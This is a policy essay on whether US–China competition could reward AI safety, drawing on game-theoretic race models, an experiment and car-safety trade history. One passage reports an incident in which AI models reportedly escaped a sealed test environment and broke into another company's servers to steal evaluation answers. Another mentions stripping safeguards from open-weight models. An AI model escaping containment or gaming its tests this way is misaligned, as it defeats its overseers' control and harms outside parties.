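# Can rivalry between states produce a race to the top on AI safety?

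## What a race to the top on AI safety would be

Most commentary on competition over artificial intelligence (AI) assumes that rival states will neglect safety. Tests take time, restrictions on what a model will do can reduce sales, and a government that fears falling behind has reason to want less of both. The argument is strongest for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because rivals are competing to lead in those models. In September 2026 President Trump answered a question about slowing AI development for safety by pointing to China: "Whoever wins AI wins." The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) also reports the view of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had just led an industry call for a slower pace, but wanted the United States to slow down only as far as it could without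 letting China catch up.

Less than three months later, Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, described safety as an area of the same competition. Thorbecke, who writes on Asian technology for Bloomberg, pointed to Chinese developers that had begun to commission outside safety tests and limit dangerous abilities. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, had already suggested that rivalry might have such an effect, because clear American leadership on safety could make American products more attractive abroad and allies more willing to back American AI over Chinese AI. But they also warned that rivalry could have the opposite effect. If Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, it might cut corners on safety to keep up.

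### Origins in regulatory competition

A race to the top is competition in which each rival gains by raising its safety standard, so standards rise. The reverse, in which each rival gains by lowering its standard, is a race to the bottom. Both terms are used in the study of regulatory competition, in which states adjust their rules to attract business, talent or influence that might go to other states. Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, traces the idea to Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described towns competing for residents through local policies. On this view, rules are a kind of product. People who dislike one town's rules move to another, and the towns learn by trial and error which rules are worth keeping.

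Smuha, a legal scholar, lists five conditions for such a process to end well, and checks AI against each.

1. Many governments must be free to make their own rules. They are, since no world body can bind states on AI.
2. Everyone must be able to see how well each set of rules works. In practice this takes a team of specialised lawyers.
3. Governments must be able to change course quickly, which is harder for the European Union's 27 members than for a town.
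4. Moving must be cheap, whereas AI companies need large data and energy infrastructure, and workers who can get visas.
5. One state's rules must not impose large costs on other states.

Smuha doubted that AI met these conditions. The fifth matters most for safety. A country that tolerates careless development will usually hurt its own citizens, which gives it a reason to stop. Smuha named two exceptions. The harm may fall only abroad, as with a system built for cyberattacks on foreign targets, or the state may not regard the result as harm.

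Even so, in 2021 Smuha did not see a full race to the bottom. Customers avoid technology they distrust, and a survey by the Capgemini Research Institute suggested that consumers spend more with companies whose AI they consider ethical. A state can therefore gain from rules that create trust. This route differs from Tiebout's, since American and Chinese developers are unlikely to move to the rival's territory for its rules. The reward has to come from third parties, such as a foreign company choosing which model to run or an allied government choosing whose technology to depend on.

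Smuha defines the "top" as an outcome in which people are appropriately protected and still get the technology's benefits. The definition above, which is based on incentives, is stricter. If two rivals tightened their rules in the same year, each for its own reasons, that would be an improvement, but it would not count as a race under that definition.

### Law, practice and actual safety

A rise in "safety standards" can mean stricter laws, more careful practice by developers, or safer systems. Legal standards are duties to test, report or obtain permission. Developers' practice includes the tests a company runs before release and two kinds of document it publishes. A safety framework is a policy on which dangers the developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set threshold. A system card, released with a model, describes the model's abilities, its safety tests and their results.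 Actual safety, which nobody observes directly, is the likelihood and scale of the harm a system will do.

An incident in July 2026 shows that the three do not always occur together. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) recounts that OpenAI models, during an internal evaluation, reportedly escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. The United States had recently introduced approval windows for new models, but these were voluntary and did not cover the incident, which took place inside the developer's research environment before any window had opened.

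Good safety practices can also fail to make a model safe when it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that a user could strip the safeguards from the newest model of the Chinese developer Zhipu for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A developer may therefore build good safeguards and describe them honestly in a system card, yet release a model that attackers can soon use without those safeguards.

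Buyers and governments can reward only demonstrable safety, the part of a system's safety that outsiders can check. Competition will therefore first improve documents, test results and certificates. These improvements will make systems safer only if the tests measure the right dangers and developers cannot pass merely by preparing for them.

### Four things called safety

Officials and companies use "safety" for at least four properties of a model, and the gains from each go to different people.

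Reliability means that the model does its task correctly every time. Buyers benefit from reliability and soon notice when it is missing, so sellers compete on it whether or not states do.

A system is secure against intrusion if outsiders cannot hijack it, extract the user's data or exploit hidden behaviour. This security benefits both the buyer and the buyer's government, which also worries about dependence on a foreign supplier. The House committees emphasise this sense of safety in their report, comparing Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. A state can compete on this kind of security by showing that its rival's product is insecure, without making its own products any safer.

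Control of political content means keeping a model's answers within limits that a government sets. This benefits that government but mostly not foreign buyers, and other states may see it as a defect. For example, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, named censorship and security shortcomings as possible risks of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Rival states cannot race to the top on political control if they disagree about whether more of it is better.

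The fourth property is the prevention of catastrophic risk, the risk of mass harm. Such harm can come from misuse of a model, for weapons or large cyberattacks, or from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or correct. Everyone benefits from preventing it, including the rival, and the buyer benefits no more than anyone else. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The most capable American models averaged 28.5, though the testers had switched off some of their safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack. That weakness does not hurt a retailer that uses the model to answer customers, but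 it can harm the people attackers target, who had no say in the retailer's purchase.

These properties overlap, since a model that resists hijacking is also harder to misuse in some ways. But evidence that buyers pay for reliability, or that governments avoid insecure suppliers, does not show that competition reduces catastrophic risk.

### The rivals and the distance between them

Governments write rules and control exports, while companies build most of the models. The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Zhipu (also called Z.ai, which makes GLM), Alibaba and Tencent. Foreign buyers choose between them, often on price. Chatham House cites an estimate by the investment firm a16z that about 80 per cent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Both powers also want the support of other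 states. One is Britain, an American ally with its own respected testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In July 2026 President Xi offered to work with countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America through a new Chinese-led body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chatham House sees little competition on safety in any of this. In its view, Washington and Beijing both concentrate on who may have AI models and neglect what the models do.

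Estimates of the American lead depend on which models are compared. CAISI and the research group Epoch AI have compared Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which only their developers can run or rent out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes the same comparison, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes it for cyber abilities alone. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so comparing open-weight models with closed ones also gave a rough estimate of the American lead.

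| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models behind best American, 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the American frontier, spring 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models behind best closed, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 behind best closed models, cyber abilities only | 6 to 7 months |
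| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro behind best closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Raschka's figure, the most recent, comes from taking the open-weight model's score on a common index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. By the same method, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The method leaves out models that companies have not released, so the leaders may be further ahead than it shows. The choice of tests also matters. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two. DeepSeek selected the tests it reported, whereas CAISI committed to its set in advance and included some tests that were not public. The gap looks even smaller as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%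 in the spring of 2026.

The House committees say the old assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That five-month gap is closer to Barry's figure of six to seven months than the committees' wording suggests.

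The gap may also widen. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing overseas, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Some Chinese progress depends on American progress. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) single out distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. If distillation matters as much as they think, an American slowdown would slow China too, and today's gap is a poor guide to what would happen then.

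The larger American companies mostly keep their models' weights closed and charge for access, whereas Chinese developers tend to publish theirs. Lambert's (2026) timeline of key open-weight models, in *Open Language Models*, has ten entries from January 2025 to August 2026, and nine are Chinese. The House committees regard China's open releases as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and quote the State Council's call for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". The practice matters for safety because it means Chinese developers often cannot correct or withdraw a model once it is out.

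A lead of a few months has two opposite effects on safety. Foreign buyers have a real alternative, so they could in principle pick the safer product. But the leader cannot hold back a release for long without losing its lead.

### A test for the effect of rivalry

A case of improvement counts as evidence for a race to the top if it meets three conditions:

1. A standard rose, whether in law, in practice or in actual safety.
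2. It rose because of a rival: someone raised it to win, or to avoid losing, buyers, allies or influence that the rival might otherwise have had.
3. It would not have risen anyway, through shared fear, domestic politics or accidents.

The third condition is the hard one, because all of those other causes were at work in the second half of 2026. Both governments feared AI. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reported experts' view that no "winner" could escape the risks. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". A government that acts from fear of the technology would act even without a competitor. At home, Chinese officials were planning legislation on the whole life cycle of AI, and American developers faced pressure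 from their own employees. Accidents and attacks were another cause. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, the House committees describe breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

Timing alone therefore proves little. The evidence would be stronger if a developer raised its standard after losing a contract to a safer competitor, or offered a stricter version only in markets that demanded one, or if the drafters of a law named a rival's law as the one to beat. The other side should also respond, since one state copying another once is not yet a race. Rivalry may also be only part of the cause, as when a government wants a rule out of fear but hurries to adopt it because of a rival.

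Thorbecke's example shows how demanding the test is. The Chinese developers' measures meet the first condition, at the level of practice. Thorbecke explains them by the debate abroad, the planned legislation and the party's wish to stay in control, but doesn't mention any foreign buyer who had switched to a safer supplier.

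## When competition rewards safety and when it punishes it

Economists and AI researchers have used formal models to work out when rivals in an AI race cut corners on safety and when they don't. Most of the models describe companies. They apply to states only if governments weigh the same factors as the companies in the models: the disadvantages of delay, the consequences of losing and the danger of a disaster. The numbers in the models are illustrative and do not estimate the real risk.

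### A race with no reward for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work extends or criticises. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

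Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. If e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race. If it chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. The second team compares two outcomes:

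- If it overtakes, it succeeds with a probability of almost s − D.
- If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the second team.

Staying behind is the better choice as long as s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is above 1.

With D = 0.2 and e = 0.8, the winner's safety level is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. The leader cannot be more careful without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. If the leader chose 0.5, for example, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3. That 30% chance of success is worth more to the second team than the 0.1 it would get by staying behind.

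The model measures capability in units of the head start a team would gain by dropping every precaution, not in months or dollars, so D = 0.2 means a lead one fifth that size. If dropping every precaution saved a developer 15 months, D = 0.2 would be a three-month lead, about the gap Raschka measured between the best closed and open-weight models in December 2026.

The winner's safety depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, doubling the lead or halving enmity raises the winner's safety to 0.5. A policy that doubles both doesn't change the winner's safety. Extra competitors usually increase the risk of disaster, because the top two are then likely to be closer together. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives an average disaster risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

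Between states, enmity depends largely on what each expects the winner to do. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that some writers expect the first state with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to be able to take over the world. A government that believed this would have an enmity level, e, close to 1. But Rendall et al. also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the US and Chinese governments may see the stakes differently.

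### Adding a reward

Nobody in this race rewards a team for being careful, so the extension below adds buyers and allies who do. It is an illustration and does not come from the published literature.

Suppose buyers and allies reward each unit of safety a developer shows with m units of competitive advantage, such as revenue, data, computing power or political support. Each unit of safety then lowers the developer's score by 1 − m instead of 1, so its score is c − (1 − m)s. To overtake, the second team must now cut its safety to below s − D/(1 − m), because each unit it gives up raises its score by less. By the same comparison as before, the winner's safety level is D/((1 − m)e), again capped at 1.

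If only part of a system's safety is demonstrable, m shrinks in proportion. The table keeps D = 0.2 and e = 0.8.

| Reward m | Winner's safety, all of it visible | Winner's safety, half of it visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

In the last row, a reward that would make the winner completely safe if all of its safety were visible leaves a 60% chance of disaster when half is hidden. Even that figure assumes that visible and hidden safety rise together, which competition does not guarantee.

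The reward also works by multiplying the lead, D, so if the rivals are level, the winner's safety stays at 0 for any reward m below 1. In that range safety is still a handicap, though a smaller one, so the reward weakens a race to the bottom without reversing it. A race to the top requires developers to gain ground by being safer, which happens only when m exceeds 1. A few foreign contracts lost over safety would therefore be evidence that safety earns some reward, but not that m exceeds 1.

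In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) derived the same kind of formula from a model in which the winner must give away part of the prize. Losing then hurts less, and enmity shrinks by a factor that takes the place of 1 − m. If the winner gives away half, and every team values the gift as highly as its own winnings, the winner's safety in the example again doubles to 0.5. For states, a credible promise to share the benefits of AI could have the same effect as a reward for safety, without outsiders having to measure safety. Such a promise is hard to make credible, since the winner might become powerful enough to ignore it.

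### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged several simplifications in their model. All teams feel the same enmity, know exactly how safe they are, and make their final choices immediately instead of reacting to each other over time. Precautions always slow teams down, although in reality a more reliable system may also be more useful. There is a single prize and a single disaster, which is equally bad for everyone. No governments can set rules, and teams cannot sign agreements.

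Its most surprising result is that more information can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if both know both. A team that knows nothing raises its chance of winning only slightly by cutting safety, but a team that discovers a close rival has a strong reason to do so.

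In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an early draft of a 2024 article, Emery, Park and Trager traced this result to two extreme assumptions: that the slightest advantage wins the race outright, and that only the winner's carelessness can cause harm. In their own model, whose players may be firms or states, a small advantage only improves the odds of winning. Publishing capabilities then leads rivals to compete less if they find they are far apart and more if they find they are close. In the model, publishing is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead almost decides the race. Emery, Park and Trager also found that the danger grows with the loser's influence on overall safety, partly because players who are behind cut more corners.

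If a lead of several months is nearly decisive, publishing exact comparisons of American and Chinese developers could make both sides less careful. If a developer that falls behind can still win back customers and influence with later models, the same comparisons could calm them.

### Conditions for responsible development

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, began with ordinary product safety. A market rewards safety when buyers and sellers both know how safe each product is and buyers prefer the safer one. Lawsuits, regulation and reputational risk add to the incentive. The three, who all worked at OpenAI, thought these incentives were weaker for AI than for most products, because buyers can rarely judge a complex model and some of the harm falls on people who bought nothing. In the illustration above, the lack of information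 shrinks the visible share of safety, while harm to third parties lowers m itself.

Companies may still prefer a safer industry and be unable to bring it about alone. Askell and colleagues named five factors that make cooperation more likely:

1. The developers trust one another.
2. All of them gain a lot if they cooperate.
3. A developer that cooperates alone does not lose much.
4. A developer that exploits the others' caution does not gain much.
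5. All of them lose heavily if nobody cooperates.

Trust is the factor most obviously missing between the United States and China. The fifth factor is present if both governments believe in catastrophic risk. The third and fourth factors depend on whether arriving first gives a lasting advantage, which Askell and colleagues treated as an open question. Later entrants to a market can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research, and AI development may have no end point. Even in an endless race, firms have reason to hurry when the gap is small. The further ahead the leader is, the less it gains by trading safety for speed, which agrees with the formula D/e.

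### Short races, long races and imitation

Armstrong's teams calculate their best response. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which simulated players tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Some players are always safe, some are never safe, and others start safe and then repeat their rival's last move. In the main example, unsafe players work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

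Whether competition rewards or punishes safety depends on how long the race is. In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than any income along the way, and the outcome depends on two thresholds.

Above the first threshold, players as a group do better by being safe. If all of them are unsafe, they finish 1.5 times as fast but keep their gains only if no setback occurs. Everyone then does worse than if all were safe when the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or about 0.33.

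The second marks the point at which safe behaviour actually spreads. An unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one. A safe player wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Added across both kinds of rival, the unsafe player's winnings are three times the safe player's, so safe behaviour spreads only when the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 0.78.

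When unsafe behaviour has a probability between 0.33 and 0.78 of causing a setback, all players would be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour still takes over. Han and colleagues called this range the dilemma zone and argued that regulation helps there. In their model, players are careful without regulation when the risk is higher, and safety rules only delay the benefits when it is lower. These boundaries stay the same when a setback hits all players in a race, not only the one who caused it.

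In a long race, steady income matters more than the prize, so players have more to lose from a setback. When the probability of a setback is 0.6, unsafe players dominate short races, while safe and conditional players dominate long ones. Unsafe behaviour also becomes rare in long races if others are likely enough to discover it, because a player who is caught loses that round's income.

How long states expect the race to last may matter as much as how long it actually lasts. Trump's "Whoever wins AI wins" describes a short race for a single prize. A government that expected decades of competition for customers and partners would have more reason to protect its reputation.

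### The 2026 laboratory experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed 338 participants recruited online, from 172 pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

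The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% acted no more safely than those facing 60%, and a separate test of players' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions.

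The clearest pattern in that analysis was that players imitated their rivals. Among players who had just played safe in a level race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). The evidence that falling behind encourages unsafe choices is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). This effect was not statistically significant without a control for the player's first move (p = 0.113), and it reversed when the player, but not the rival, had just been unsafe.

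These are correlations within one short game. Setbacks hurt only the player who risked them, so the experiment is weak evidence about shared catastrophe. It also had no buyers or allies to reward safe players. The results give some support to the conditional strategies in Han's earlier model. If officials behave like these participants, they will become less careful when they see a rival being careless. They may also become more careful when they see a rival taking care, since players were more likely to switch to safe development after the other side made a safe move.

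### When fear of disaster is enough

Rivals may also hold back without any reward, because a disaster would ruin them too. This restraint would be welcome, but under the test set out earlier it would count as a result of shared fear, not a race to the top.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied this possibility using a model of two firms that can change their speed of AI development at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what that knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's.

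In the model, the outcome depends on the hazard that racing creates, expressed as a rate, and on two cutoffs, a lower one of (1 − g)(α − β) and an upper one of (1 − g)α. In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

- With a hazard below 0.5, permanent restraint by both firms cannot last, because either would gain by racing.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are stable, and each firm does best by matching what it expects of the other.
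- Above 1, racing at all times is no longer stable, while restraint is.

The middle range is the most relevant to diplomacy. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both slowed down. But if its rival always races, a leader earns 0.3396 by slowing for a while and 0.3448 by racing from the start. That 1.5% loss from slowing is enough to keep both racing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a shared and well-founded belief that the danger is high could make restraint possible, and each government would then need some assurance about the other's plans.

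Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. If a firm can conceal its progress for six months and g is 0.5, it can build a lead equal to three months of work at full speed before its rival notices. In the middle range, restraint therefore lasts only if the rival discovers the progress soon enough. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, restraint can last however long discovery takes.

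Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy lowers the risk, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it makes restraint harder to sustain. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's breach if they see it. States compete over years and can respond too, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better on this point. It also supports inspecting AI models inside companies before release, which Fudenberg and Koh suggest an outside evaluator could do.

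*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is less hopeful about fear. It describes a contest in which each side moves early to stop the other from moving first, and concludes that the shared danger cancels out of the decision, so fear of the rival dominates.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar result for some markets. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe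 would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Two of their results bear directly on states. First, extra resources always speed up development, but in a race with few competitors they can also make it safer, because firms can then put more into both speed and safety. Depriving a rival of computing power could therefore leave it slower and less careful. Second, a firm can gain from a believable commitment to caution, because its competitors respond by slowing down too. For a government, the hard part would be getting a foreign rival to believe such a commitment.

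### One careful racer or a common rule

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, expects one careful racer to do less good. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies moving from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The scenario takes its main assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if the companies race. In this scenario, the companies finish in 18 months if they race. Under a common rule that maximised their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

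Each company counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, and speed also improves its chance of a commercial prize. The prize matters most in Gan's calculation. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and they may even speed up if the prize is small enough. The commitment to caution that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model therefore works only if the rival responds to it. Whether a rival state would respond is an empirical question that neither model can settle.

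Gan also found that better safety work does not by itself slow a race. If every company had to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. But the companies would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule would allow. Gan drew the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If foreign buyers rewarded well-tested models, the risk at each level of capability might similarly fall while developers reached dangerous levels sooner.

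Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applied the same framework to two countries. The follower starts six months behind and owes 81% of its initial progress to ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the supply of ideas gradually runs out, and the follower takes 12 months to catch up. The leader therefore has some room to be careful alone, but not much. Rules that slow only the leader can raise the total risk, because the follower may catch up just when both countries' systems are most dangerous.

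In this model, a mutual pause leaves both countries better off if each can detect a secret breach in time to respond. That time shrinks as computing power grows, because a country that breaks the pause can advance faster. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time drops from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. Monitoring is worth its cost only while the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months, so the agreement holds for 18.9 months. If both sides also do matching safety research that the other can verify, it holds for 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

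The example depends on how the follower makes progress. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring a breach would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If Chinese developers rely on distillation as much as tilmanr and Schaeffer think, 12 months is the better estimate, though 4.4 months becomes more relevant as China's own research and computing power grow.

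## How safety standards rose through trade in cars and ships

Governments have had little time to respond to one another's AI safety rules, but they have responded to each other's rules on traded goods for decades. Political scientists studied those responses in the 1990s, when critics of globalisation predicted that open markets would force countries to weaken their protections.

### The California effect

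The critics' model was Delaware. A company can register in any US state and do business in all of them, so states competed for registration fees by relaxing their company law, and Delaware won. The political scientist David Vogel argued in his 1995 book *Trading Up* that trade in products can raise standards instead. His main example was California, which had led other states on car emissions standards since the early 1970s.

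Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, describe how this "California effect" works. A carmaker that wants to sell in a large, strict market must redesign its cars. Once it has paid for the redesign, it gains if its home country adopts the same rule, because it can build one version for both markets and its domestic competitors that do not export must bear a cost it has already paid. The exporter therefore lobbies on the same side as environmental groups. Canada, for example, gradually tightened its emissions standards as California and the US government changed theirs. The direction of the pressure depends on the trading partner. If most Canadian exports had gone to Mexico, the pressure on Canada would have been quite different.

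ICCT (2017), a research group on clean transport, pointed out that a rule about which cars may be sold raises costs equally for all producers, wherever they build. Carmakers therefore cannot avoid such a rule by moving their factories.

The effect is much weaker for rules about how a product is made. Steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel from a clean one, so a foreign buyer has no reason to prefer the clean producer. In the European Union, product rules often rose to about the level of the strictest members, such as Germany and Denmark, which could otherwise have kept out goods that fell short. Rules on production, however, often only codified what most members already did.

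### Bradford's conditions for the Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, applied the idea to the European Union and called the spread of EU rules abroad the Brussels effect. The rules spread because firms apply them worldwide or because other states copy them. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014) sets out five conditions for this, four of which concern the state and what it regulates. The state needs a consumer market too large for foreign firms to give up. It needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions able to write and enforce detailed rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. It must also regulate something, such as sales to its consumers, that cannot move to a country with looser rules the way capital can.

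The fifth condition is that firms cannot, or prefer not to, make a separate product for each market. Bradford gave several reasons for this in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021). A global merger cannot go ahead in only some countries. Privacy protections may be too deep in a product's design to remove for certain users. Separate versions may cost too much, or a company may not want customers elsewhere to learn that it protects Europeans better. Bradford thought China could one day have a similar influence if it opened its market, but expected this to take a long time because its consumers were not yet rich enough to demand strict protection.

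Bradford calls the effect *de facto* when firms apply a rule worldwide and *de jure* when other states copy the rule into their own law. The *de facto* effect often happens without the *de jure* one. For example, many companies follow Europe's rules on privacy and food safety, even though American law on these subjects has stayed different. Bradford therefore says there is often no race to the top. One state sets the rule, and its rivals gain nothing by going further.

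From 2009 Japan paid buyers roughly $700 to $1,500 towards a new car that beat a fuel-economy target. *Global Policy Spillovers* (Ito, Sallee and Smith, 2026) compares models that Japanese carmakers sold in both Japan and the United States with models they sold in the United States but not in Japan. It estimates that the subsidy improved the fuel economy of the affected cars by 25.2% in Japan and by 8.65% in the United States. The American improvement was about a third as large as the Japanese one, and no American rule required it. Because Americans buy more cars and drive them further, most of the cut in carbon emissions took place in the United States.

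Some evidence also suggests that states tighten their own laws. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* reports that developing countries that export cars to markets with stricter emissions standards tend to have stricter standards at home. This is a correlation, but Vogel's account predicts it.

### Chinese cars in European crash tests

The first Chinese car on sale in Europe was the Landwind, an off-road vehicle made by Jiangling. In October 2005 it scored zero out of five in a crash test by the German motoring club ADAC, according to GoAuto's *Zero-star Landwind* (2005). The test was similar to those of Euro NCAP, an independent body that crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. China Daily's *Chinese car passes crash test in Germany* (2005) reported the importer's reply that the car had passed another German test and met all EU regulations. The two results could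 both be right, because the law set only a minimum. Jiangling had to withdraw the car from Europe, according to Gasgoo's *China's Brilliance, Jiangling vehicles return to Europe*.

ADAC then gave one star to a saloon from another Chinese maker, Brilliance (DW, *Chinese Car Crumples*, 2007). Brilliance reworked the design, and a Spanish test house gave it three stars, according to DW's *First Cars by Chinese Manufacturer Enter German Market*. But the tests were also getting harder. In 2009 a smaller Brilliance model got no stars under new rules, though Autocar reported that it would have earned three under the old ones. Landwind returned in 2010 with a people carrier that still had no side airbags or electronic stability control, and Euro NCAP (2010) gave it two stars.

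By the 2020s Chinese cars were doing much better in European safety tests. Inside China Auto's *firefly Gets Highest Adult Occupant Score in EuroNCAP* (2025) counted 35 that had earned five stars since 2023 and only four that had fallen short. In September 2026, after the rules had been tightened again, Euro NCAP (2026) gave five stars to three more Chinese cars. A new model from the European brand CUPRA got four stars, or five with an optional safety pack. In 2025, Chinese models made up 7% of new car sales in the EU and nearly 10% in Britain.

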